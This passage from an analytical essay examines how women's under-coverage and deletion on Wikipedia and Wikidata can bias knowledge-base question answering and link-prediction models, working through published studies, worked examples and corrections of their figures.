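Recognised achievement is the benchmark that comes closest to isolating what editors do. By this standard, Zhang and Terveen found no clear shortfall of women in Wikidata, and women are again overrepresented among the biologists with articles. However, the benchmark depends on recognition being fair. If a prize committee passed over deserving women and Wikidata copied its list exactly, Wikidata would appear fair. Editors may not rely on awards, either. In the German survey, the number of awards did not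 predict who had a Wikipedia article, while press coverage had a small positive effect.

None of these yardsticks measures whether a database answers questions correctly. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a knowledge base in which every US president is a man. The presidents are far from gender parity, but none is missing, so a program that used the knowledge base to list them would be right.

### Deletion on Wikipedia

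Once an article exists, other editors can try to remove it. In the main procedure, an editor nominates the article, others argue for about a week, and an administrator keeps it, deletes it, merges it into another article or replaces it with a redirect. Clear-cut cases can go through "speedy deletion" without a discussion. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) recounts how an editor flagged an article about Donna Strickland for speedy deletion less than six minutes after somebody created it on 7 March 2014. The article soon disappeared. Strickland still had no article when she won the Nobel Prize in 2018, although her two co-winners had been in Wikipedia since 2005.

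Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Fewer than 19% of all biographies on the English Wikipedia were about women, but more than 25% of the nominated ones were. After discussion, editors kept about 25% of the women's biographies and 17% of the men's. Tripodi treats each kept article as a mistaken nomination, and concludes that editors misjudge notable women as non-notable more often than they do notable men.

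Editors keep nominated biographies of women at a higher rate than those of men, but this doesn't cancel out the extra nominations. If women are the subjects of a quarter of nominated biographies, these rates imply that about 23% of the biographies that editors delete, merge or redirect are about women, which is still more than their share of all biographies.

Comparing nominations to all existing biographies, though, would show some excess for women even if editors paid no attention to gender, because new articles tend to be short and attract more scrutiny, and women have a larger share of new articles than of old ones. To avoid this problem, Huq and Ciampaglia measured the time from creation to nomination, using 1,975,779 biographies and discussions from 2001 to 2023. Editors still nominated women's biographies sooner than men's. They also took longer to agree to delete them, and they merged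 or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse.

However, an article's age doesn't measure its quality. If beginners write more of the women's biographies, perhaps at events meant to recruit them, those drafts could be nominated for deletion for reasons unrelated to the subject's gender. But some of Tripodi's cases are hard to explain this way. The first version of an article about Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded two fashion museums, linked to seven credible independent sources, including *The Washington Post*. An editor still moved it out of the main encyclopedia, saying it did not yet show that she was notable.

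*From Wikipedia to AI Answers*, the summary of a Wikimania conference talk, describes a newer study of 2,317 biographies in deletion discussions from January to March 2025. Editors kept women's biographies more often than men's, but the women's also had stronger references. The researchers suggest that women have to meet a higher standard of evidence. Another explanation is that campaigners now write better-sourced articles about women because they expect a challenge, and that editors judge everybody by the same standard. Comparing women and men with equally good references would separate the two explanations. If editors kept a smaller share of the women's biographies, that would show a higher standard for women.

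Deleting a biography from Wikipedia usually affects Wikidata less than it might seem, because the person's Wikidata item can remain after the article is deleted. Huq and Ciampaglia relied on this when they identified 87,873 biographies in deletion discussions by matching the titles to Wikidata's records of people, including people whose articles had been deleted.

Tripodi gives one example of apparent losses from Wikidata itself. Women's share of biographies fell from 17.90% to 17.53% in a week of February 2018, which Tripodi attributes to deletions of women's records. That is hard to believe, because with about 1.5 million biographies in total, a fall of that size would require the loss of more than 6,000 women in a week. Tripodi's data contain only 22,174 nominations for deletion in 38 months, for women and men combined. A change in the underlying count seems more likely.

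The consequences are more direct for VisKoP, which filters out people who have no Wikipedia page of their own. If editors delete a woman's article or merge it into a man's, she can drop out of the system's next copy of the data even if her Wikidata item is intact.

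## How a missing person changes an answer

In the ethics statement of the VisKoP paper, under "Potential Misuse", Yao and colleagues give their counts of women and men and warn that the imbalance can lead to gender-biased answers because "a number of females do not exist in the KB". They don't describe any question that VisKoP answered wrongly for this reason, or any test for such errors. Their user study was unlikely to reveal one, because none of its 20 questions asks about gender and Jennifer Lawrence is the only woman in them.

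The counts alone can't support the warning. A knowledge base can contain few women without missing any who belong in it, and a real omission changes only some answers.

### What makes an answer biased

An answer is biased if it differs from what a complete knowledge base would return, in a direction that depends on gender. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) calls the complete version the "ideal" knowledge base, which contains every true statement about its subject. The paper points out that this idea works only for categories with clear boundaries. Nobel Prize winners are such a category, but "scientist" could mean anyone with a doctorate or only people who work as scientists, so no count of women scientists is definitely wrong until someone chooses a definition.

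Gender bias is hard to judge from a single answer. If a program says that two people shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics because Donna Strickland is missing from Wikidata, the answer is no more wrong than if Arthur Ashkin were missing instead. To find bias in errors like this, a researcher has to check across many questions whether women are missing from the answers more often than comparable men. A single answer can be biased only if it is about gender, such as a figure for women's share of a profession.

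Kraft and Usbeck would consider this definition of fairness incomplete. They want data that describe the world as it should be, because a program that draws statistical inferences from an accurate, all-male list of presidents may treat women as ineligible for the office. That is a good reason to worry about predictions, but the list is still a correct answer.

### One missing laureate

Razniewski and colleagues stopped naming incomplete items in their papers because readers kept completing them. The table below therefore uses a hypothetical knowledge base that is complete up to 2026 except for Strickland, who does have an item in Wikidata. The totals come from atom*innen's *Nobel Prize in Physics*, a chart that shows 226 prizes to men and 5 to women. John Bardeen won twice, so those 231 prizes went to 230 people.

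| Question about the physics prize | Complete data | Without Strickland |
|---|---|---|
| Who won in 2018? | Ashkin, Mourou, Strickland | Ashkin, Mourou |
| How many women have won? | 5 | 4 |
| What share of the winners are women? | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Who was the youngest winner in 2018? | Strickland | Mourou |
| Who was the first woman to win after 1963? | Strickland | Andrea Ghez |
| Did any woman win between 1964 and 2019? | Yes | No |
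| When was Donna Strickland born? | 1959 | No answer, or another person's birth date |

Only the last question gives the user much chance of noticing that someone is missing. A list of two winners for 2018 looks normal because two people shared 32 of the 117 physics prizes awarded by 2023, according to the Nobel organisation's *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Physics*.

When a person's item is missing from Wikidata, a query that only sets conditions for people to meet can leave out names, but the names it returns are still correct. A question containing "no" or "without" can return wrong answers. For example, a program asked for the years in which no woman won the physics prize would wrongly include 2018 if the woman who won that year had no item.

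A missing person can also change an answer that isn't a person. If somebody asks which universities employed the 2018 winners, the query has to go through the winners' items. Without Strickland's item, it won't return the University of Waterloo, even if the university's own item is complete and correct.

### Counts and shares

Suppose that *N* people belong in a category and that a share *s* of them are women. The knowledge base covers women at the rate *c_f* and men at the rate *c_m*. Razniewski and colleagues call a coverage rate "recall". With these rates, the knowledge base contains *N·s·c_f* women and *N·(1 − s)·c_m* men. Dividing the women by the total gives the share that a program would report, *s′*:

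**s′ = s·c_f / (s·c_f + (1 − s)·c_m)**

*N* cancels out, so the size of the category makes no difference to the share. Here is the calculation for a category of 1,000 people:

| | Women | Men | Total | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who belong | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Coverage rate | 60% | 80% | 74% | |
| People in the knowledge base | 180 | 560 | 740 | 24.3% |

The program's count is 260 people too low, and its figure for women's share is almost six percentage points too low. If the knowledge base also covered 80% of the women, it would contain 240 women and 560 men. The count would still be wrong, at 800, but the share would be correct, at 30%.

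A male majority in the data does not by itself show that the data omit women more often than men. If 70% of the people in a category are men, a knowledge base that omits a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women will still be 70% male.

Rewriting the formula in terms of odds, meaning the number of women per man, makes it easier to see what does distort the share:

**s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × c_f / c_m**

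The two coverage rates affect the share only through their ratio. Rates of 60% and 80% distort it as much as rates of 30% and 40%, although the lower rates leave half as many people in the count.

This is why VisKoP's 18.9% doesn't show whether its answers are biased. If women and men are covered at equal rates, women's true share of the people who belong in the knowledge base is also 18.9%. If women's coverage rate is three-quarters of men's, their true share is 23.7%, and if it is a quarter higher than men's, their true share is 15.7%. Yao and colleagues' counts are equally consistent with all three cases.

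Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar's study of American biology professors provides an example of the third case. Women in the study were 25% more likely than men to have an English Wikipedia article. They made up 36.1% of the professors, and the formula puts their share of those with an article at 41.5%, which matches the study's count. A system that kept only people with an English article would overstate women's share of these professors by more than five points. It would also miss 92% of the professors, so its counts of them would be far too low.

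The coverage rates have to be those for the category in the question. Suppose there are 1,000 footballers, 10% of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 90% of them women. A knowledge base contains 90% of the footballers and 10% of the nurses, and covers women and men equally within each profession. Questions about women's share of either profession get the right answer. Across both professions, though, women are half of the 2,000 people but only 18% of those in the knowledge base (180 of 1,000), even though no editor treated a woman differently from a man in the same job.

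### Records and firsts

For a question about who has the most of something, the query ranks the people it finds and returns the one at the top. If the real record holder is missing, it returns the highest-ranked person it finds instead. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of "the astronomer who discovered most planets", which may get a wrong answer if Geoffrey Marcy is absent.

With the coverage rates from the worked example, a woman who holds a record has a 40% chance of being missing from the knowledge base, and a man has a 20% chance. Suppose the program answers 100 such questions, and women hold 30 of the records, in line with their share of the category. On average, the knowledge base will lack 12 of those women and 14 of the 70 men. The program will then name the wrong person 26 times, and the correct answer is a woman in nearly half of those cases. Some of the people it wrongly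 names are also women, so it names a woman about 24 times instead of 30.

These figures assume that record holders are covered no better than others in their category, which is often untrue. Record holders for prizes or sales tend to be famous, and Zhang and Terveen found no significant gender difference in coverage even among ordinary award winners. The risk is probably greater for records that have little to do with fame, such as the oldest living member of a profession.

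A missing person can also lower someone else's ranking. Razniewski and colleagues' sample entry for Marie Curie lists eight people she advised, including Marguerite Perey. If Perey's item were missing, a program that ranked scientists by how many people they advised would count only seven for Curie, and she could fall in the ranking even though her own item was intact.

Questions about who was first rank people by date. *Five of physics foremost researchers* (Wahlgren, 2023) lists Curie as the first of the five women to win the physics prize, in 1903. Without her item, the program would name Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won in 1963, an error of 60 years. For men, the error would be only one year, because without Wilhelm Röntgen, who won the first prize in 1901, the program would name the winners from 1902.

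Equal coverage rates would not remove this difference. In a small group, the gap to the next-ranked person is usually larger, so omitting one person changes the answer more. Yao and colleagues' warning is therefore more relevant here than it is for shares, because having few women can make answers about them more sensitive to omissions even when the knowledge base omits both genders at the same rate.

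### Yes-or-no questions

When asked whether a category contains any women, a program needs to find only one in the knowledge base to answer "yes" correctly, so it wrongly answers "no" only if all of them are missing. If *k* women belong in the category and each independently has probability *c_f* of being covered, the probability of a false "no" is (1 − *c_f*)^*k*. With a coverage rate of 60%, that is 40% for one woman, 16% for two and about 1% for five.

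Even if Wikidata covered 80% of both women and men, a category with one woman and 50 men would have a 20% chance of a false "no" when someone asks whether it includes any women. The chance of a false "no" about men would be practically zero, assuming each person's omission is independent of the others. That assumption probably understates the risk for larger groups, since whatever caused editors to miss one woman, such as a lack of sources in their language, may also have caused them to miss the others.

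A missing person can cause a false "yes" to questions with "all" or "only". For example, if the only woman among the winners is missing from Wikidata, the answer to "Were all the winners men?" will wrongly be "yes".

Razniewski and colleagues point out that a program may answer "no" to a question like "Does Harvard have a physics department?" only because the information is missing. On the open-world reading, the program could avoid this mistake by replying "unknown" whenever it finds nothing. But then it could never answer "no", even to questions about complete lists, and few users would accept that for long.

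### Questions about a named person

If the user asks about Strickland by name and she has no item, the first step of the query finds nothing. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) calls this a "missing topic entity". The paper distinguishes it from cases where the person in the question is present but somebody on the path to the answer is missing, and from cases where every item is present but a fact is missing.

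A missing topic entity is the easiest of these for a program to detect, provided that it doesn't accept a near match. Strickland is a common surname, so a program that has to return something may pick another Strickland and give the user that person's birth date.

Some systems can decline to answer. The one described in *RetinaQA* (2024) returns "No Knowledge" when it cannot build a valid query from the knowledge base, and "No Answer" when it builds one but the result is empty. Declining correctly has proved difficult. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) adapted a standard set of questions so that the knowledge base could no longer answer some of them. Three leading systems of the time performed worse on the adapted set and often flagged unanswerable questions for the wrong reasons.

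A system that refused every unanswerable question would still miss most of the errors in the Strickland table. *RetinaQA* uses Patidar and colleagues' definition, under which a question is answerable if a valid query for it returns a non-empty answer. The query for the 2018 winners returns two names, so the question counts as answerable and the system has no reason to refuse. It also has no reason to refuse when a query returns a count that is too low or a record that belongs to somebody else. Refusals therefore mainly protect users who already know of a missing woman and ask about her by name.

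### Missing statements

A query can miss a person whose item lacks a statement, just as it misses a person who has no item, so the coverage rate depends on which statements are needed to answer the question. Suppose that 80% of the women and 80% of the men in a profession have items, and that all of the men's items give an occupation but only 75% of the women's do. A query that selects people by occupation then covers 60% of the women and 80% of the men. These rates are the same as in the worked example and produce the same wrong answers, even though women and men are equally likely to have an item.

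Almost a fifth of the people in Kronk's download have no gender statement. A query for women or for men in a profession leaves all of them out, but a query for everybody in the profession still returns them.

This can lower women's share even when women and men are equally likely to lack a gender statement. Suppose a fifth of the 180 women and a fifth of the 560 men in the worked example lose theirs. The program now finds 144 women, 448 men and 740 people in total. Dividing the number of women by the number of people with a known gender gives 24.3%, as before, but dividing it by all 740 gives 19.5%. A user who asks "How many women are there?" and then "How many people are there?" will get the lower figure without knowing that there was a choice of denominator. If the program assumes that everyone not recorded as a woman is a man, it will report that men are 80.5% of the group, when the true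 share is 70%.

Kronk's figures on sexual orientation show how much an answer can depend on the treatment of missing statements. Only 15,240 people, or 0.234% of the total, have a statement about their sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those are not heterosexual. If everyone without a statement is counted as heterosexual, the share who are not heterosexual drops to 0.15%. Neither result is close to the figure of about 12% that Kronk cites from international surveys, probably because editors don't often record that somebody is heterosexual.

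Missing statements can add people to an answer as well as remove them. Razniewski and colleagues use the example of a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. On the closed-world reading, the query returns every winner without a US citizenship statement, including any American whose citizenship nobody entered. On the open-world reading, it returns nobody, because any winner might have US citizenship that the knowledge base doesn't record.

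Vague values and missing qualifiers can also keep a person out of an answer. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) uses six measures of how richly an item describes its subject. At least three matter for queries: how specific the values are, how many qualifiers the statements have, and how many other items link to the item. A query that follows links from a prize or a university depends on these incoming links.

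To measure specificity, Nwachukwu and colleagues compare each item with others of its kind. A value found in half of a property's recorded statements scores one bit (−log₂ ½), and a value found in one of 1,024 scores ten. They give more weight to properties that many items in the group have. An item's overall specificity is the average of these scores, adjusted for the number of statements, so a writer whose item contains only the usual basics scores low.

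In a comparison of writers by gender and citizenship, the gender gap for British writers contrasted with the gap for Nigerian writers. A single figure for how well Wikidata describes women would hide that contrast. The scores are also only a rough guide to wrong answers, because an item can have many rare details and still lack the one statement that a question needs.

### VisKoP's count of Nobel laureates

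One question in the VisKoP paper's user study is "How many people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics?" The paper gives 186 as the correct answer, which readers can check against a complete list of winners.

The count of 186 was 35 too low. *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Physics* gives a total of 224 people by the end of 2023, five of them women. Three of the 224, Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier, won that October (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2023*, 2023), after the paper appeared in July. The right answer in July was therefore 221 people, four of them women.

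The age of the data could explain some of the shortfall, but two years of new winners can't account for a gap of 35. VisKoP's copy of Wikidata probably dates from 2021, when the total was 215 people before the October announcement and 218 after it. Rushton (2022), in *Nobel prize for physics*, gave 219 laureates at the end of September 2022, which is 218 people when Bardeen is counted only once. Against the totals for 2021, the answer is still 29 to 32 short. Any system that runs on an old copy falls further behind as new winners are announced, and by 2025 the Nobel organisation's *All Nobel Prizes in Physics* listed 229 people.

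The bias that Yao and colleagues warned about, that women are missing, can't be the main explanation for this incomplete count. Only four women had won by July 2023, so at least 31 of the 35 missing winners were men. The paper doesn't list which winners are among the 186. Women's share of that count would be 2.2% if all four women are included, slightly above the true 1.8%, and zero if none are.

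Somebody may have copied the number from an old source. A blog post, *The Nobel Prize in Physics* (2009), gives 186 as the number of people who had won by 2009. Its next sentence gives 183, the total from a year earlier, which shows that old totals can remain in use. Still, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The total rose from 186 to 221 in 13 yearly steps between 2009 and 2022, so 14 of the 36 numbers in that range were correct at the end of some year. A wrong count that fell in the range by chance would have a better than one-in-three chance of matching one of them.

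Another answer in the study suggests that the numbers came from VisKoP's own knowledge base. The paper gives 566 as the number of video games that Sony published in 2020, a figure that probably had no outside source. If 186 also came from a query, the most likely explanation for the missing winners is that some of their items lacked the award statement or that the query didn't reach all of them. The rule that removed people without a Wikipedia page is a less likely explanation, because physics laureates almost always have one. VisKoP users can open the step before the count and read the names, so anyone with the original data could find out who was missing.

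Whatever its origin, 186 was the study's gold answer, the one treated as correct. A tester who looked up the prize elsewhere and entered 221 would not have matched it. If researchers take their gold answers from the knowledge base they are testing, a system can get a perfect score while omitting everyone missing from the knowledge base.

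## How systems that predict missing facts reproduce the imbalance

VisKoP answers only from recorded facts, while other systems try to predict missing ones. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, found 9,028,271 people in a copy of Wikidata from March 2021. About 30% had no occupation recorded, more than 83% had no language and more than 97% had no religion.

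A correct prediction can add a missing statement, so that an answer includes a person it would otherwise have left out. But the predictions are based on patterns in the facts already recorded, and most of the people in those facts are men.

### How link prediction works

Link prediction means guessing an unrecorded fact from patterns in the recorded ones. Each fact has a head, a relation and a tail, such as "Strickland, occupation, physicist". A link prediction program gives every entity and relation an embedding, which is a list of numbers that starts out random. During training, a scoring function combines a fact's three lists into one score, and the program adjusts the numbers until recorded facts score higher than false ones made by swapping in a random head or tail. To fill a gap, the program tries each entity in the empty place and ranks the entities by score.

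The best-known scoring function, TransE, uses a simple rule:

**head + relation ≈ tail**

The closer the sum is to the tail, the more plausible the program rates the fact. Real embeddings usually have 100 numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a person's embedding is (1, 2) and the embedding for "occupation" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3). If "physicist" is at (4, 4) and "nurse" is at (6, 3), the sum is one unit from physicist and two from nurse, so the program ranks physicist first.

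Gender can affect this ranking because the same embedding has to fit all the facts about a person. If a woman's item gives her gender, her embedding plus the one for "sex or gender" should be near "female". Training therefore tends to pull women's embeddings towards each other. If most of the recorded nurses are women, training also tends to put "nurse" near the sum of a typical woman's embedding and the one for "occupation". For a woman with no recorded occupation, that sum may then be closer to "nurse" than it is for a man with similar other facts.

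Gender is hard to remove from the embeddings. Kraft and Usbeck describe one attempt that did not fully remove the targeted bias, probably because other facts about a person revealed the same information. After a second attempt, a program could barely guess gender from the embeddings, and predictions of occupation were as accurate as before.

### Measuring gender in the embeddings

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, looked for gender bias in embeddings of Wikidata. They first compared the scores of one man and one woman, Barack and Michelle Obama, for every profession. The results were mostly noise. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although the data contained 1,077 male commanders and no female ones.

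The method compares each person's embedding with a slightly altered version of it. It shifts the embedding so that the score for "male" rises and the score for "female" falls, recalculates the score for every profession, and averages the changes over everybody in the database. It also makes the same comparison with the shift reversed.

In the two-number example, suppose a shift towards "female" moves the person from (1, 2) to (2, 2). Adding "occupation" now gives (5, 3):

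| | Distance to physicist | Distance to nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Original person | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same person, shifted towards "female" | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The program now ranks nurse first, although nothing about the person's career has changed.

Fisher and colleagues scored TransE with a dot product instead of a distance, which means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. With that version, the effect of the shift towards "male" reduces to a short formula:

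**change in score = α × (male − female) · profession**

Here α is the size of the shift, and the three words stand for the embeddings of those entities. The person's own embedding cancels out, so the change is the same for everybody. For TransE, the measure therefore depends only on how far a profession's embedding lies in the direction from "female" to "male".

These are some of the professions with the largest changes:

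| Profession | Women | Men | Women's share | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 280 | 6,664 | 4.0% | 0.121 towards male |
| Engineer | 1,124 | 27,333 | 3.9% | 0.103 towards male |
| Priest | 270 | 21,781 | 1.2% | 0.089 towards male |
| Homekeeper | 322 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.120 towards female |
| Activist | 2,102 | 1,344 | 61.0% | 0.110 towards female |
| Nurse | 1,896 | 212 | 89.9% | 0.108 towards female |

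The changes only broadly follow the counts. "Banker" is more strongly male than "priest", even though a larger share of the bankers than of the priests are women, and "activist" scores slightly higher than "nurse". Fisher and colleagues could not say why, because each embedding depends on so many connected facts.

A change in score doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a small shift may leave the ranking unchanged. The researchers were more concerned about programs that check new facts before adding them to a database. Such a program would be less likely to accept a claim that a woman is a politician than the same claim about a man. If it rejected true facts about women for this reason, the next round of training would use even more lopsided data.

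### Different algorithms, different biased occupations

In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) applied Fisher and colleagues' measure to Wikidata's records for 13 countries and regions. They trained TransE and another algorithm, ComplEx, on the same 22 million facts, then compared the occupations each ranked as most male and most female. For Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the two algorithms' top-20 lists shared no occupations, either for men or for women.

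For both Kenya and the United States, the two algorithms' lists of the top 80 occupations agreed about as much as random lists would, with slightly more agreement on American women's occupations. Das and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Kenya's scores were much higher, at 0.70 for male occupations and 0.63 for female ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the United States. Kenya had only 100 occupations in the data, so two lists of 80 drawn at random would score about 0.67. The United States had 1,886, so random lists of 80 would score about 0.02.

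Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Kraft and Usbeck cite 2021 research that found Fisher and colleagues' measure doesn't compare well across types of embedding, and they advise using it only within one type. Whatever the cause, a list of the most biased occupations from a single algorithm is weak evidence about Wikidata itself.

### Who comes top of the ranking

Radstok and colleagues tested the rankings on Wikidata12k, a small subset of Wikidata. They used TransE to list the 100 people most likely to have each of five occupations. They then added more women to the data, retrained the model and produced the lists again.

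| Occupation | Women in original data | Women in top 100 | Women after additions | Women in new top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

The original data had 619 male politicians and 96 female ones, and the top 100 predictions had 80 men and 20 women. The paper's introduction instead lists men as 80% of the politicians in the data, and the predictions as 83.6% men and 12.4% women, which don't add up to 100%. The introduction's figures for the data and the predictions seem to have been swapped, and some digits mistyped.

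The swap reverses the finding. According to the introduction, the model exaggerated the male majority. In the results table, it reproduced most of that majority, but women made up a slightly larger share of its top-ranked people than of the data in all five occupations. The test counts only the gender of the people ranked at the top, so a model could match the ratio in the data perfectly and still be wrong about who is a politician.

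Radstok and colleagues first tried to correct the imbalance by generating artificial women, blending the embeddings of real ones. This didn't balance the predictions. They suspected that the artificial women were too similar to the real ones, and so only made the already female parts of the embedding space more female.

Radstok and colleagues then added real women from the full Wikidata, which raised the number of women from 717 to 3,610 and left the 4,905 men unchanged. This overcorrected the imbalance in the predictions. Women were just under half of the football players in the enlarged data but 92% of the top 100. Radstok and colleagues suggest that having more people in the data made the predictions more variable. But random variation should raise women's share in some occupations and lower it in others, and it rose in all five. It also rose in all five with a second algorithm, DistMult,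 although that algorithm's figure for football players was almost exactly right, at 50%.

Another possible explanation is how the women were chosen. Radstok and colleagues picked those whose facts overlapped most with the facts already in the subset. People with more connections in the data may be easier for a model to rank near the top.

According to Kraft and Usbeck, Radstok and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy doesn't scale, because Wikidata has few or no women to add in some categories, such as US presidents. It does work when Wikidata includes women who are missing from the subset.

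### Accuracy for women and men

For question answering, it matters most whether a system restores missing facts about women as reliably as facts about men. Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, tested this for 21 countries and regions. For each occupation, they hid the occupation statements of half the people who had it, trained embeddings on what was left, and had a classifier decide who belonged. This is how often it correctly recognised people who had the occupation:

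| Algorithm | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% | 86% |
| DistMult | 84% | 83% |
| CompGCN | 85% | 85% |
| GeKC | 90% | 81% |

With GeKC, the newest of the four, the classifier missed 19% of the women and 10% of the men. With CompGCN, it missed women and men at the same rate. These figures are averages that weight every occupation equally. An occupation needed only two men and two women to be included, so some of the underlying rates are based on very few people.

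Answers can be biased even if error rates are equal for women and men. With GeKC, the classifier also assigned an occupation to 7% of the people who didn't have it, at the same rate for women and men. Suppose that a database has 100,000 people, 20% of them women, and that it already lists all 1,000 nurses, 90% of them women. A program with the same 7% error rate would wrongly list about 6,900 of the other people as nurses, and four in five of them would be men. Women's share of the listed nurses would fall from 90% to about 28%, because the people added by mistake would have roughly the same gender ratio as the whole database.

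A working system would use a much stricter cut-off than this classifier. Das and Soni's figures don't show how women and men would compare at that cut-off.

Das and Soni also grouped the 21 places by their patterns of bias. The groups separate the Global North from the Global South less cleanly than they reported, since with both CompGCN and GeKC, New Zealand and South Korea are in the same group as Egypt and Nigeria. The grouping may also partly reflect how much data each place has, because it starts from the number of occupations showing each type of bias, and larger datasets have more occupations.

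### Adding text to the predictions

Embeddings like TransE's use only the recorded links. Later models also use text about each entity, which they process with a language model already trained on a large amount of writing. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023) compared three graph-only models with two versions of SimKGC, which also uses the opening section of each person's Wikipedia article.

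Their dataset had about 3.1 million Wikidata facts covering 1.27 million people. They asked each model to predict people's occupations and measured three gaps between women and men:

- The selection gap compares men's and women's shares of the people assigned to an occupation.
- The precision gap compares how often those assignments were correct.
- The recall gap compares how many of the people who really had an occupation the model found.

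| Model | Selection gap | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 |
| DistMult | 0.47 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| RotatE | 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| SimKGC | 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| SimKGC, other version | 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.43 |

Schwertmann and colleagues concluded that the models that used text tended to be more biased. This is true by their definitions, because all three gaps were generally larger, but women wouldn't necessarily be better off with the graph-only models.

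SimKGC had higher recall for women than for men, meaning that it found the right occupation more often for women. The graph-only models had small recall gaps largely because they found few correct occupations. TransE's recall was nearly twice as high for men (0.09) as for women (0.05), although the gap was only 0.04.

The selection gap is also hard to interpret as harm. Men were 85% of the people in the test, so a model whose predictions matched the data would have a gap of around 0.7. Every model had a smaller gap than that, and SimKGC came closest. The paper says SimKGC's gap was the largest by 0.10, but that compares it with DistMult. TransE had a gap of 0.51, so the difference between the two largest gaps was 0.06.

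The sample was also small. Only 149 of the 1,020 test facts about people of known gender were about women. Six of those 149 were about lawyers, one was about a football player and none were about screenwriters, yet each occupation had the same weight in the averages.

### Language models that fill gaps from memory

Recent question-answering systems often let a language model follow links through the knowledge base one at a time. When a fact is missing, the model can fill it in or continue without it. Researchers usually test such systems by deleting facts from a knowledge base and asking questions that depend on them.

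Missing facts can reduce accuracy less than one might expect. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a system that combines link prediction with a language model. On a standard set of questions, the system's top answer was right 83.7% of the time with the complete knowledge base, and 77.6% and 72.3% with two versions that had facts removed.

Some missing facts harm question answering more than others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to about 30% of the supporting facts for 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. When the missing facts were close to the correct answer, scores fell by 10.3 to 21.3 points out of 100. Removing facts near the subject of the question often made little difference, and it improved some systems' scores, perhaps because fewer distracting facts remained.

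For the four language models that Wang and colleagues tested without any special search method, scores fell by 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 points on questions with one when facts near the answer were missing. Many questions about people have several answers, such as who shared a prize. The drop was also much larger for questions that had few supporting facts to begin with (26.7 points) than for those that had many (7.4). This could disadvantage women if their items have fewer statements, as Zhang and Terveen found. But the difference they found was only about 7%, and Wang and colleagues did not compare results for women and men.

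Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, compared two ways of dealing with a gap. A system called GoG has the language model fill in the missing fact from memory. Their own system, TGComplete, looks for a supporting passage in Wikipedia and leaves the gap open if it finds none. They tested both with 40% deletion on two sets of 300 questions:

| | GoG, harder questions | TGComplete, harder questions | GoG, easier questions | TGComplete, easier questions |
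|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts filled in | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Share matching a deleted fact | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

Very few of GoG's additions matched the facts that the researchers had deleted, though some of the others may still have been true. Neither difference in correct answers was statistically significant, so leaving gaps open did not detectably reduce accuracy. Both systems ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now well behind the best ones, and a stronger model would probably reproduce more facts from its training data.

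Most of the filled-in facts made no difference to the answers. Only 3% to 9% of the correct answers depended on a filled-in fact that had no textual support. Another 12% to 31% had no path through the knowledge base, so the language model had supplied them directly. Even when TGComplete abstains from adding a fact, it can still answer the question from the language model's memory.

This could help a woman who is missing from the knowledge base but well known elsewhere. It probably helps a woman less if little has been published about her, because a language model has had less chance to learn about her.

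Requiring written evidence has a similar weakness. Between 76% and 96% of the correct facts that the two systems proposed had no supporting passage, even after a search of all 6,040 articles in the collection. A rule that rejects unsupported facts will reject many true ones, and it could reject more of them for women if less has been written about them. Kang and colleagues compared datasets, deletion rates and types of relation, so their results leave this question open. To test it directly, researchers could delete the same facts about similar women and men, then compare how many the system restored for each group.

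A related experiment did measure gender, though it used retrieved text instead of a knowledge base. In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues gave two language models a collection of more than 70,000 short biographies, most of them of men. They asked 220 questions of the form "Name a person known for working as a chemist", and the models had to choose between a man and a woman. Both models chose men more often with the biographies than without them.

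Neither choice was wrong, so the experiment measured the models' preferences, not their accuracy. The prompt also told the models to answer from the biography they were shown, which was usually a man's and probably described one of the two people they could choose between. A model that followed this instruction would therefore usually have chosen a man. The results are better evidence of how a male-heavy source passes on its imbalance than of prejudice in the models.

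### Why prediction cannot add a missing person

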